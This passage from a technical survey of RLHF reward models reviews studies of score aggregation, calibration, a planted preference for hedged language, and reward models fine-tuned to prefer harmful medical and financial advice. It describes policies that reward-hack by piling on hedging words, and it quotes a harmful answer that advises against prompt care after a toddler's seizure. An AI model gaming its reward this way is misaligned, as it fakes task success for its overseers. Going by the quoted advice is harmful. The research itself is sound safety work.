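Step 3 takes little compute because the head has only a few thousand parameters, while the network has billions. Suppose that two datasets have gradients of lengths 2 and 1 that point in opposite directions. Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 cancel them, so the head moves towards neither dataset. Unless the gradients cancel completely, a small step of the head against their weighted sum reduces the loss on every dataset. This prevents four datasets from moving the head in a direction that increases the loss on the fifth. However, if the two gradients point the same way, MORE gives all the weight to the shorter one, even if the model still has much to learn from the other dataset.

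In the first version of the study, MORE raised average accuracy from 60.1% to 62.4%. Most of the gain came from Harmless, the outvoted dataset, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 61.9%. Training on the datasets in sequence, with Harmless last, did about as well, with an average of 62.5%. With MORE, however, the developer does not have to search for a good order.

### Calibration and model size

Accuracy ignores how confident a reward model is. A model is well calibrated if the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by its score gaps match how often its choices are right. To measure this, researchers sort the pairs into bins by predicted probability and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

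ECE = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |accuracy − average predicted probability|

Suppose a reward model gives its choice a 90% probability in 60 pairs and is right in 48 of them, or 80%. In another 40 pairs it gives its choice a 60% probability and is right in 24, or 60%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. A probability of 90% corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2 points and one of 80% to a gap of 1.4, so the model's larger gaps are more than 50% too large, and this over-rewarding shows up as calibration error.

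The final version, which Zeng and colleagues (2024) published in the findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, used two sizes of Pythia and two of Meta's LLaMA-2. It took about 40,000 pairs from each dataset, repeating pairs from the smaller ones. The accuracies below are averages over the five test sets:

| Base model | Accuracy: five separate models | Accuracy: one pooled model | Accuracy: MORE | ECE: separate | ECE: pooled | ECE: MORE |
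|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.5% | 62.6% | 63.3% | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 65.4% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 69.4% | 70.1% | 70.3% | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70.3% | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.050 |

Pooling lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 2.9 points but didn't lower the accuracy of the two largest. Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models can accommodate diverse preferences if they have enough data. The accuracy results fit this conclusion, although the LLaMA-2 models also had different pretraining from the Pythia models. The calibration results don't fit it, because pooling increased the calibration error at every size, and most for the 13-billion-parameter model.

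MORE reduced the pooled model's calibration error by a third at the smallest size and by a tenth at the largest. Some of this reduction came from a change of scale. On Helpful, MORE shrank the 7-billion-parameter model's extreme gaps by about a quarter in both directions, to averages of 0.81 and −0.55 points. Dividing every score by 1.3, or multiplying β by 1.3 when training the policy, would have had a similar effect. But on Harmless, MORE also reduced the number of extreme gaps in the wrong direction from 77 to 57, which a change of scale cannot do.

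Zeng and colleagues tested the reward models' effect on a policy using rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-N answers. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, judging each pair in both orders. Inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. Reward models with lower calibration error produced better policies, and MORE's policies did best overall.

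Calibration itself is unlikely to be the cause. Rejection sampling uses only the ranking of answers to a prompt, so multiplying all the scores by a constant would change the ECE but not the policy. Reward models with lower ECE probably also ranked answers better. A round of rejection sampling moves the policy only about as far as best-of-N does, so the experiment provides little evidence about over-optimisation in longer training.

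### What one score learns from people who disagree

The larger models could probably fit both the Helpful and Harmless datasets because the prompts showed which standard applied. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same two datasets scored replies to harmful requests by their harmlessness and replies to ordinary requests by their helpfulness.

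Often the prompt gives no such clue. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they followed. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they win pairwise comparisons. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give each answer any score.

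An example from their appendix shows how this can overrule a majority. Three groups of people rank answers A, B and C as follows:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | B | A |

A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 90% of those with C, an average of 65%. C averages 25%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although 60% of people rank A first and only 30% rank B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can reject an option that beats every other option head to head.

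Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these percentages puts B about 0.15 points above A, a gap so small that it matters only when β is low. This order also depends on C, which almost nobody wants, because A would have scored higher if labellers had compared only A and B. Including an answer in the dataset can therefore change which of two others the policy learns to give.

Labellers can exploit this rule too. If the 60% who prefer A claimed to like C more than B, B's average would fall to 35%, C's would rise to 55%, and A would win with its 60%.

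Comparisons don't record how much people care, so following the majority in every comparison would not solve the whole problem. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few who need this aid lose a great deal when the chatbot stops mentioning the grants, but each of their choices counts the same as anyone else's.

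No method that uses only pairwise choices can always recover the average benefit. Suppose half the people prefer A and half prefer B. The preference data look identical whether B's supporters gain 3 points from it and its opponents lose 1, or its supporters gain 1 and its opponents lose 3. B is better on average in the first case and worse in the second. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer.

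### Scores that record disagreement

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of one number. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, as PURM does, and uses this loss when a labeller prefers A to B:

loss = −ln Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(…) is the probability that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In both versions, the spread of scores is meant to represent disagreement between standards, so it should persist even with unlimited data.

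A developer can then train the policy on a low percentile of the distribution. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, because some labellers valued its helpfulness and others objected to the harm. A refusal has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Although its mean is lower, the refusal has a higher first percentile, at 0.3 compared with −0.3 for the harmful answer.

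Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF. Because the prompts revealed which standard was used to label the replies, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers), with one safe and one harmful reply in each pair.

| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
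|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-score version, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ten-score version got 25 pairs wrong, compared with 47 for the ordinary pooled model, but it was two points less accurate on helpfulness. Using its mean instead of the first percentile would have raised the error rate to 32.1%, so the benefit came from the cautious choice of percentile.

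The predicted distributions also helped detect mixed standards. In the mean-and-spread version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness labels and 77% when it trained on harmlessness labels, but only 53% when it trained on both. A developer could treat a drop like this as a sign of mixed standards, even without a record of who applied which standard.

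The relabelling made the conflict stronger than in the original data, and GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it applied the same standard. The researchers did not train a policy against the new scores. Using a low percentile penalises any answer that divides labellers, whether they object to serious harm or to an unfamiliar style, and the preference data do not directly measure how strongly anyone objects. When developers know which standard or group a label came from, they can use separate attribute heads or cluster the data instead.

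### Single-score models in 2026

Newer reward models still struggle when the prompt states what the user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 configurations on 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in each set respond to the same original request but differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, language models wrote a new prompt that made it the most suitable of the four. For a request to define armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use at a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt has two paraphrases, for 13,164 prompts in all.

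The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, preferred the suitable answer in 69.97% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It ranked the suitable answer first in 49.2% of the sets of four, just below the highest result for any model, 49.3%. If errors in the three comparisons were independent, a model with 70% pairwise accuracy would rank the suitable answer first only 34% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in particular sets, where the model probably misses entirely what the prompt asks for.

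Paraphrasing the prompt often changed the ranking. Skywork's model ranked all four answers identically under the three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, did so in only 16% when asked to rank them directly, although its pairwise accuracy was almost the same. Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code answers for correctness, so these failures concern style more than errors of fact. But language models wrote the prompts and answers, and real users may express their preferences differently.

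A low score on *RMGAP* can mean either that the network failed to detect a quality or that it detected the quality but gave it the wrong weight. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) examine the features beneath the head in *Probing Preference Representations*, using a benchmark called MRMBench. They freeze a reward model and train a small classifier on its features to predict one attribute at a time: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. The Easy version has two labels per attribute, such as harmful and harmless, and the Hard version adds an intermediate label.

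GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the best average on both versions, 79.6% on Easy and 67.0% on Hard. A baseline reward model that Wang and colleagues trained from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-source preference data averaged 75.2% and 62.0%. No reward model ranked near the top on every attribute. RM-Mistral-7B tied for the highest Easy score on correctness (74.5%) but scored 67.3% on harmlessness, compared with 90.9% for GPM-LLaMA.

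Some of the high scores mean little. Five reward models have the same Easy score on complexity, 90.9%, which suggests that their classifiers chose the most common label every time. The harmlessness scores vary much more and are better evidence of differences between the models.

Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs and used each to train a policy with PPO. For every attribute, the correlation between the reward model's Hard score and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. However, the reward models differed mainly in the amount of training data, and more data could improve both the score and the win rate. The correlation therefore does not show that the benchmark can distinguish between reward models trained on datasets of the same size but with different mixes.

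The features can also help identify unreliable scores during training. Wang and colleagues grouped the features of labelled answers into clusters for each attribute, then during PPO discarded any new answer whose features were far from every cluster. The policy's win rate against its starting model was 62.5%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random.

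## A planted preference for hedged language and the grouping of scores

Public preference datasets differ in many ways, so when a policy trained on a mixture of them goes wrong, the cause is hard to isolate. Viswanathan and colleagues built a mixture with only two kinds of preference pairs. Most favor answers that follow the user's instructions, and a minority favor hedged language. Because the researchers knew which preferences they had planted, they could watch a policy learn each one. They also tested a remedy that gives answers with similar scores the same reward.

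### Two preferences in known proportions

The prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, wrote the answers, and the researchers sorted them into four groups:

| | Confident language | Hedged language |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instructions | A | C |
| Fails to follow them | B | D |

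Hedged answers use words such as "possibly" and "maybe" and avoid intensifiers such as "very" and "absolutely".

The main pairs compare answers in the same tone, A with B or C with D, and the answer that follows the instructions is labelled as better. The planted pairs compare answers that are equally successful, A with C or B with D, and the hedged answer is labelled as better. One dataset contains 90% main pairs and 10% planted pairs, and the other has an 80/20 split. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on each dataset, starting from the same Llama model.

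The labels make C the best group and B the worst, but no pair compares a correct confident answer (A) with a wrong hedged one (D). The order of A and D therefore depends on whether the reward model learns a larger bonus for correctness or for hedging.

An idealised calculation shows how the proportions matter. Suppose the score is the sum of a correctness bonus u and a hedging bonus v, and let p and q be the shares of main and planted pairs. Gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss then raises the bonuses at the rates

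du/dt = p / (1 + e^u)

dv/dt = q / (1 + e^v)

Once both bonuses are large, e^u is roughly pt and e^v is roughly qt, so u − v approaches ln(p/q). A correct confident answer would then score about 2.2 points higher than a wrong hedged one with the 90/10 mixture, but only 1.4 points higher with the 80/20 mixture. These gaps assume that the wrong answer contains as much hedging as the hedged answers in the training pairs. If each additional hedging word raises the score, a policy needs fewer of them to close the smaller gap. A real network may also learn the hedging bonus faster than in this calculation, because hedging words are easier to detect than whether an answer follows an arbitrary instruction.

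### How the policy changed

Viswanathan and colleagues trained policies against the two reward models, again starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran each condition three times. Under both mixtures, the policies got better at following instructions and then got worse.

With the 80/20 mixture, hedging words became much more common while task success fell. One prompt was a riddle about something that is easy to get into but hard to get out of. At step 32 of training, the policy answered that it was probably a casino, with a nightclub or a bar as alternatives. By step 112, it was writing sentences such as "You may be a mystery but you can guess possibly due to". With the 90/10 mixture, task success also fell, but hedging did not dominate the answers in the same way.

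A tenth of the pairs was therefore enough to do some damage, even though every main pair still favoured the correct answer. The order of events resembles that in the earlier invented example of hedging, where training first removed plain errors and then led to answers whose style made up for their faults in the reward score.

Real reward models have unintended preferences too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five strong reward models and found persistent biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and a bias towards the styles of particular language models. Overconfidence is nearly the opposite of the planted preference, so a policy trained on one of these models might hedge too little. Viswanathan and colleagues also mention the references to goblins in OpenAI's models as an example from production. Such biases are rarely as clean as the planted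 one, which had perfectly consistent labels and a known share of the data.

### Equally good answers with different scores

Viswanathan and colleagues trace the problem to oversensitivity, the tendency of a reward model to give different scores to equally good answers. They split a reward model's performance into two parts:

discriminative ability = P(r(a) − r(b) > ε, given that a is better than b)

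specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| < ε, given that a and b are equally good)

Here ε is a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a tie. Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. If a tie requires identical scores, accuracy over all pairs is a weighted average of the two parts:

accuracy = P(one is better) × discriminative ability + P(equally good) × specificity

Ordinary preference tests leave out the equally good pairs, so they measure only discriminative ability.

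A reward model can do perfectly on such a test and still be highly oversensitive. Suppose its scores are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 for wrong answers, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for correct ones. Every correct answer outscores every wrong one, but the scores of two correct answers differ by more than 0.1 points 81% of the time and are almost never identical, because the scores are continuous.

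The Wimbledon question from earlier shows the same problem in a real model. Skywork V1 scored Djokovic, the singles champion, 18 points above Farah, a doubles champion. Farah's score was only half a point from that of Sock, the wrong answer. At β = 1, an 18-point gap multiplies the odds of naming Djokovic over Farah by e¹⁸, or about 66 million, although both names are correct.

One could object that Djokovic is the better answer, because many people who ask the question probably mean the singles. Specificity depends on someone judging which answers are equally good, which is harder with two essays than with two names.

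The Wimbledon gap does no harm to correctness, but oversensitivity becomes dangerous when the extra score comes from something the policy can keep adding. A plain correct answer and a hedged correct answer follow the instructions equally well, but the planted preference gives the hedged one a higher score, so the policy can raise its score by hedging without improving at the task. Eventually it finds answers in which the hedging interferes with following the instructions.

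GRPO can make small differences in score matter even more, because the original version divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Eight answers with scores evenly spaced between 3.00 and 3.07 produce the same training signal as eight evenly spaced between 3 and 10. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) cites an earlier observation that this division can turn minimal gaps into "illusory advantages".

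*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores amplifies the noise when the answers to a prompt are nearly equal in quality. With a Bradley–Terry style reward, removing the division improved the policy's win rates on two general benchmarks and made its answers more varied. Removing it made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free.

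### Grouping the scores

The remedy that Viswanathan and colleagues propose, reward clustering, leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. It works on a batch of answers during policy training:

1. Score each answer, then score it four more times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units on each pass. The variation among these scores gives an estimated standard deviation σ for the answer.
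2. For each pair of answers, treat the two scores as independent normal variables and calculate the probability that they lie within Δ points of each other.
3. Start with every answer in its own group and repeatedly merge the closest groups. Allow a merger only if every pair in the new group has a probability above a threshold p*.
4. Order the groups by their average score and give them consecutive whole numbers as rewards.

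For scores with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the probability in step 2 is

P(|r₁ − r₂| < Δ) = Φ((Δ − (μ₁ − μ₂)) / s) − Φ((−Δ − (μ₁ − μ₂)) / s), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8. Suppose a batch contains only Djokovic, Farah and Sock, and dropout gives each score a standard deviation of 2. Farah and Sock are half a point apart, so the probability that their scores are equivalent is above 99.9%, and they form one group. The probability for Djokovic and Farah is only about 0.2%, so Djokovic receives the higher reward, while Farah and Sock share the lower one.

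The method groups scores without using the answers' wording, the preference data or the network's internal features, so it cannot identify Farah as the correct answer. In this example, it removes Sock's undeserved lead over Farah but leaves Djokovic's lead over Farah in place because that gap is far larger than Δ. The method turns some overlaps between good and bad answers into ties, which keep the policy from getting worse at choosing between them but don't help it improve.

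A similar effect could block gradual drift toward hedging. If one more hedging word raises the score by less than the tolerance, a slightly more hedged answer falls in the same group as its neighbours and earns nothing extra. A heavily hedged answer that scores far above the rest can still form its own group, but its lead over the next group is one point, however large the original gap was.

The requirement on every pair in step 3 prevents long chains. Without it, answers scored 0, 6, 12 and 18 could all end up in one group because each is close to the next. However, the requirement also makes the boundary between groups arbitrary. With the same standard deviation of 2, scores of 0 and 5 merge, and a score of 12 must then stay apart because it is too far from 0. The answers at 5 and 12 receive different rewards even though they would have passed the test as a pair.

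The dropout passes may contribute little. When σ is small compared with Δ, the probability is close to one for scores less than Δ apart and close to zero for the rest, so the rule reduces to a limit on the gap between scores. Developers also usually train reward models without dropout, so the variation across passes is only a rough guide to the model's uncertainty.

Viswanathan and colleagues report that 3, 4, 8 or 12 passes gave nearly identical results for Skywork V1. In that comparison, however, the average of discriminative ability and specificity was between 70.7% and 70.9%, compared with 70.8% for the original scores and 74.9% for clustering in the main results. The comparison must have used settings under which grouping hardly changed the average, so it is weak evidence about how many passes the method needs when it works.

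### The cost in ranking ability

Merging scores inevitably creates some ties between good and bad answers. Viswanathan and colleagues work out this cost for the simplest case, in which answers are either good or bad and a single threshold halfway between the two average scores turns each score into a 0 or a 1. Let ρ be the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and measure the tolerance ε as a fraction of that gap. With normally distributed noise:

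| | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | Φ(ρ(1 − ε)/√2) | 2Φ(ερ/√2) − 1 |
| Two groups | Φ(ρ/2)² | 1 − 2Φ(ρ/2)Φ(−ρ/2) |

With ρ = 3 and ε = 0.1, grouping lowers discriminative ability from 97% to 87% and raises specificity from 17% to 88%. Most of the loss in discriminative ability comes from pairs whose scores become tied. The share of pairs in which the bad answer scores strictly higher falls from 1.7% to 0.4%.

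Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, in this setting, grouping raises the average of the two measures at every noise level and every tolerance below 1. The average weights them equally, but a developer who mainly wants to tell good answers from bad ones could reasonably choose other weights. Ties also carry no information, so a policy may learn more slowly from grouped scores.

The proof depends on a well-placed threshold. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, a threshold of 0.5 separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, so equally good answers always receive the same reward. Moving the threshold to 0 puts half the wrong answers in the upper group. Two wrong answers then receive different rewards half the time, and a correct answer ties with a wrong one half the time.

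A larger gap between the theory and the hedging experiment is the kind of error each involves. The theory assumes random errors that are independent of the answer's content, so they give the policy no consistent feature to exploit. The planted preference is systematic, because more hedging reliably raises the score. The theorem therefore supports grouping as a way to reduce oversensitivity, but evidence that grouping limits reward hacking has to come from the experiments.

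### Four reward models on the Ties test

Tests of specificity need prompts with several equally good answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote 102 of them by hand, with some help from AI models, for the Ties subset of *REWARDBENCH 2*. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. The benchmark's other five domains are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. In each, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

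Ties has its own scoring rule, which weights accuracy at 0.6 and margin at 0.4. A reward model passes the accuracy test on a prompt if every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and passes the margin test if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one exceeds the spread among the correct answers' scores. Because the benchmark's overall score averages the six domains equally, one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one of the 495 prompts about staying on topic.

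Mixing preference data seems to help on this test. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork, separately and together. For a model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the Ties score was 62.4 with Tulu data, 56.0 with Skywork data and 87.6 with both. The combination also beat the better single collection by 3 to 8 points for the four other base models of similar size that they trained all three ways. Each figure is for the best model from several training settings, but the results suggest that pooling can reduce arbitrary score differences between equally good answers as well as create conflicts.

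Viswanathan and colleagues applied clustering to four existing reward models, including ArmoRM, which combines scores for separate attributes. They counted two answers as tied if their scores differed by less than 10% of the range for that prompt. Each cell gives the percentage with the original scores, then with grouped ones:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Standard accuracy | Standard margin |
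|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 → 74.5 | 52.0 → 62.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 → 67.7 | 46.1 → 40.2 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 → 35.3 | 44.1 → 59.8 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 → 36.3 | 20.6 → 54.9 |

Specificity rose for all four models, but standard accuracy fell by 20 to 48 points. In the accuracy test, a single tie between a correct answer and a wrong one fails the whole prompt, so a loss of less than 2 points in discriminative ability lowered Skywork V1's accuracy by 24.5 points. The combined Ties score also fell for every model, for example from 80.2 to 69.8 for Skywork V1 and from 67.7 to 45.1 for GRM.

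The paper calls the loss of discriminative ability modest, which fits the two Skywork models better than GRM, which lost 14.4 points. Malik and colleagues give ArmoRM a Ties score of 66.3, but Viswanathan and colleagues measured 49.4 before any grouping, so the two evaluations must differ in some detail.

Simpler ways of handling the scores did worse on the average of the two new measures. Averaging four dropout scores changed little for three models and lowered the result for GRM, so the gains don't come from dropout alone. Splitting the answers at the median score raised specificity to about 60% but lowered discriminative ability to about 67%, and only 3 of the 102 prompts passed the accuracy test. A median split puts half the answers in each group regardless of how many are correct, so it misplaces the threshold as in the previous example.

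Clustering requires tuning but no further training of the reward model. The researchers used 13 handwritten prompts to choose Δ and p* for each reward model. They set Δ to 10 for the Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM because the models' scores have different scales.

A reward model's benchmark score only partly predicts its effect on a policy. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the overall RewardBench 2 score and performance in best-of-16 sampling, but a weaker relationship for Ties. When they trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, those with overall scores between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similar results. A reward model built on a different base model from the policy often failed to improve the policy, even if its benchmark score was high. Training a policy on the grouped scores is therefore a much better test of the method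 than benchmark scores are.

### Training on grouped scores

In the planted-preference experiment, grouping the scores reduced the use of hedging words and preserved task success. On the casino riddle, the policy trained on grouped scores still hedged a little at step 32. By step 64 its answer was plain, with one mild hedge near the end, and it gave the same answer at step 112.

Clipping, which limits the most extreme 20% of scores, performed well with the 90/10 mixture but very badly with the 80/20 mixture. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping lost the reward for following instructions when the hedging reward carried more weight. This could happen if the highest scores in a group belong to hedged answers, some correct and some wrong. A cap then gives them all the same reward, so the correct ones earn no more than the wrong ones, while an unhedged answer can still gain by adding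 hedges. Grouping can also give such answers the same reward, but only when their scores are close enough, whereas clipping does this at the ends of the range however far apart the scores are.

The researchers then used the four existing reward models without planting a preference in them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 30,000 prompts about mathematics and precise instructions and 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Llama generated eight answers to each prompt, and the reward came only from the reward model. The four reward models, two KL coefficients and three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons between original and grouped scores, each based on three runs.

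Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the other 14 differences fell within that margin. If grouping had no effect, random variation would produce perhaps one or two improvements this large, so ten is good evidence of a real benefit. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, because all three benchmarks tested the same trained policies.

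The paper reports no regressions, but the results on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, are less reassuring. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and the standard deviation across runs for three of the reward models. The untrained policy solved 47.2%.

| Reward model | β = 0.01, original | β = 0.01, grouped | β = 0.05, original | β = 0.05, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
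| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |

GRM gained most from grouping at the lower KL coefficient, though the policy still ended slightly below its starting point. For Skywork V2 at the higher coefficient, grouping lowered the average by 18 points. Figures of that size imply two runs near 50% and one near zero. The failed run made the standard deviation so large that the drop did not count as significant. If the result reflects a one-in-three chance of failure, that would matter a great deal to a developer who trains only one policy.

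Grouped scores from ArmoRM also led to a failure on MATH at the lower coefficient. In both cases the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the problem it was supposed to solve. Viswanathan and colleagues note that the original scores sometimes caused the same failure, so grouping did not introduce it. But their claim that grouping "either maintains or improves" every reward model as a teacher is too strong for Skywork V2, which also had the smallest improvement on the Ties test.

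Grouping increased the average running time by 15%, as throughput fell from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute. All the policies started from one 8-billion-parameter model, and all training used GRPO. PPO compares a score with a prediction instead of with other answers in a group, so whole-number rewards could affect it differently. The experiments did not test GRPO without division by the standard deviation, a change that takes less compute and addresses part of the same problem. Half the training prompts were ordinary conversations, but the benchmarks covered only mathematics and checkable instructions, where developers have less need for a preference reward model.

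### Other coarse rewards

*Echo-N1* (2025), a project on training empathetic chatbots, provides some evidence from open-ended conversation. Its reward model estimated the probability that the policy's reply was better than a reference reply. Using a discrete version of this probability as the reward produced better results than using the probability directly, and it delayed the start of reward hacking. This method has a natural threshold, since a reply is either better or worse than the reference, but every prompt needs a reference reply of suitable quality.

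Developers can also build the levels into the reward model from the start. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded labels, which record which answer a person prefers and how strongly. These models predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. Graded labels can directly record that two answers are nearly equal, whereas clustering estimates this from the scores. However, they require a new reward model and more detailed labelling, and they would still reflect a labeller's consistent preference for hedged answers.

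## Preferences that spread beyond the setting they were trained in

Training a model on one kind of prompt also changes how it responds to others. In RLHF, a preference can spread this way in the reward model, which then scores answers wrongly in domains that its new training data didn't cover, as a 2026 experiment on harmful advice shows. A preference can also spread in the policy, which then repeats a behaviour that was rewarded in one setting in others where it isn't rewarded, as OpenAI's account of the goblins in ChatGPT shows.

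### A thousand pairs of harmful advice

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Researchers first described it in language models fine-tuned on insecure code, which then gave harmful answers on unrelated topics. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, looked for the same effect in reward models. They took two strong open reward models from Skywork, one built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one on Qwen3-8B, and fine-tuned each on 1,000 preference pairs about either medicine or personal finance. In every pair, they labelled the harmful answer as preferred.

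The harmful answers sound competent. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure, which came with a fever. The harmful answer says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, while the good answer says a medical professional should see the child that day to rule out anything more serious. The researchers matched the two sets of answers for length and hedging. They also wrote prompts in which the user states no belief or plan, so that a reward model could not fit the data by favouring answers that agree with the user.

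The 799 test pairs cover eight domains, and each fine-tuned model was trained on only one of them. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so the reward models are unlikely to have merely recognised the style of the training answers. This table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher, with the training domain in italics. Before fine-tuning, this percentage was zero in every domain for both reward models.

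| Test domain | Llama, medical pairs | Llama, financial pairs | Qwen, medical pairs | Qwen, financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 86 | 98 | 91 | 98 |
| Financial | 83 | *100* | 90 | *100* |
| Home and DIY safety | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Legal | 97 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Medical | *99* | 97 | *100* | 99 |
| Relationships | 55 | 90 | 69 | 90 |
| Sports | 95 | 98 | 99 | 95 |
| Technology and security | 86 | 98 | 85 | 89 |
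| All | 87.6 | 97.6 | 91.5 | 95.7 |

The paper also gives a total of 95.5% for the Llama model trained on financial pairs, but the results by domain average 97.6%. The financial pairs had the wider effect in both reward models, and relationship advice was affected least. Qwen's total was higher than Llama's after medical training and slightly lower after financial training. Almost every result comes from a single run, so differences of this size mean little. The two reward models also come from the same laboratory, so their agreement is limited evidence about reward models in general.

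The effect was weaker on prompts that were less like requests for advice. Puri and Prakash built another 800 pairs around eight open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. The harmful answer scored higher in 16.9% of these pairs for the Llama model trained on medical data and 36.9% for the one trained on financial data. For the Qwen models, the rates were 23.7% and 51.0%, respectively. The rate for the Llama model trained on financial data was 90% on a question about a husband and 3% on one about historical figures. The reward models seem to have learned to favour plausible bad advice more than harmful answers in general.

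The change lowered scores only slightly on a standard benchmark, RewardBench 2, where the Llama model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training. Both scores are still above the unmodified Qwen model's 77.9, so a developer who chose between them by overall score would pick a reward model that favours dangerous advice. The safety score fell further, from 96.3 to 85.3 and 89.8 respectively, but would still look respectable to someone who had not seen the original score.

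To check whether any narrow fine-tuning would have this effect, the researchers trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The harmful answer then scored higher in 9.5% of test pairs for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen. These experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full network. When the researchers trained all of Llama's weights, the share rose to 19.4% for the control and to 92.6% for the model trained on harmful medical pairs.

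Politeness training did some harm. The polite answers were longer, hedged more and named fewer possible causes of a symptom, and the harmful test answers were also more reassuring than the alternatives. A developer who collects medical comparisons that favour a kind manner could make the reward model worse at judging medical substance, even if the data contains no bad advice.

### Language models trained on the same pairs

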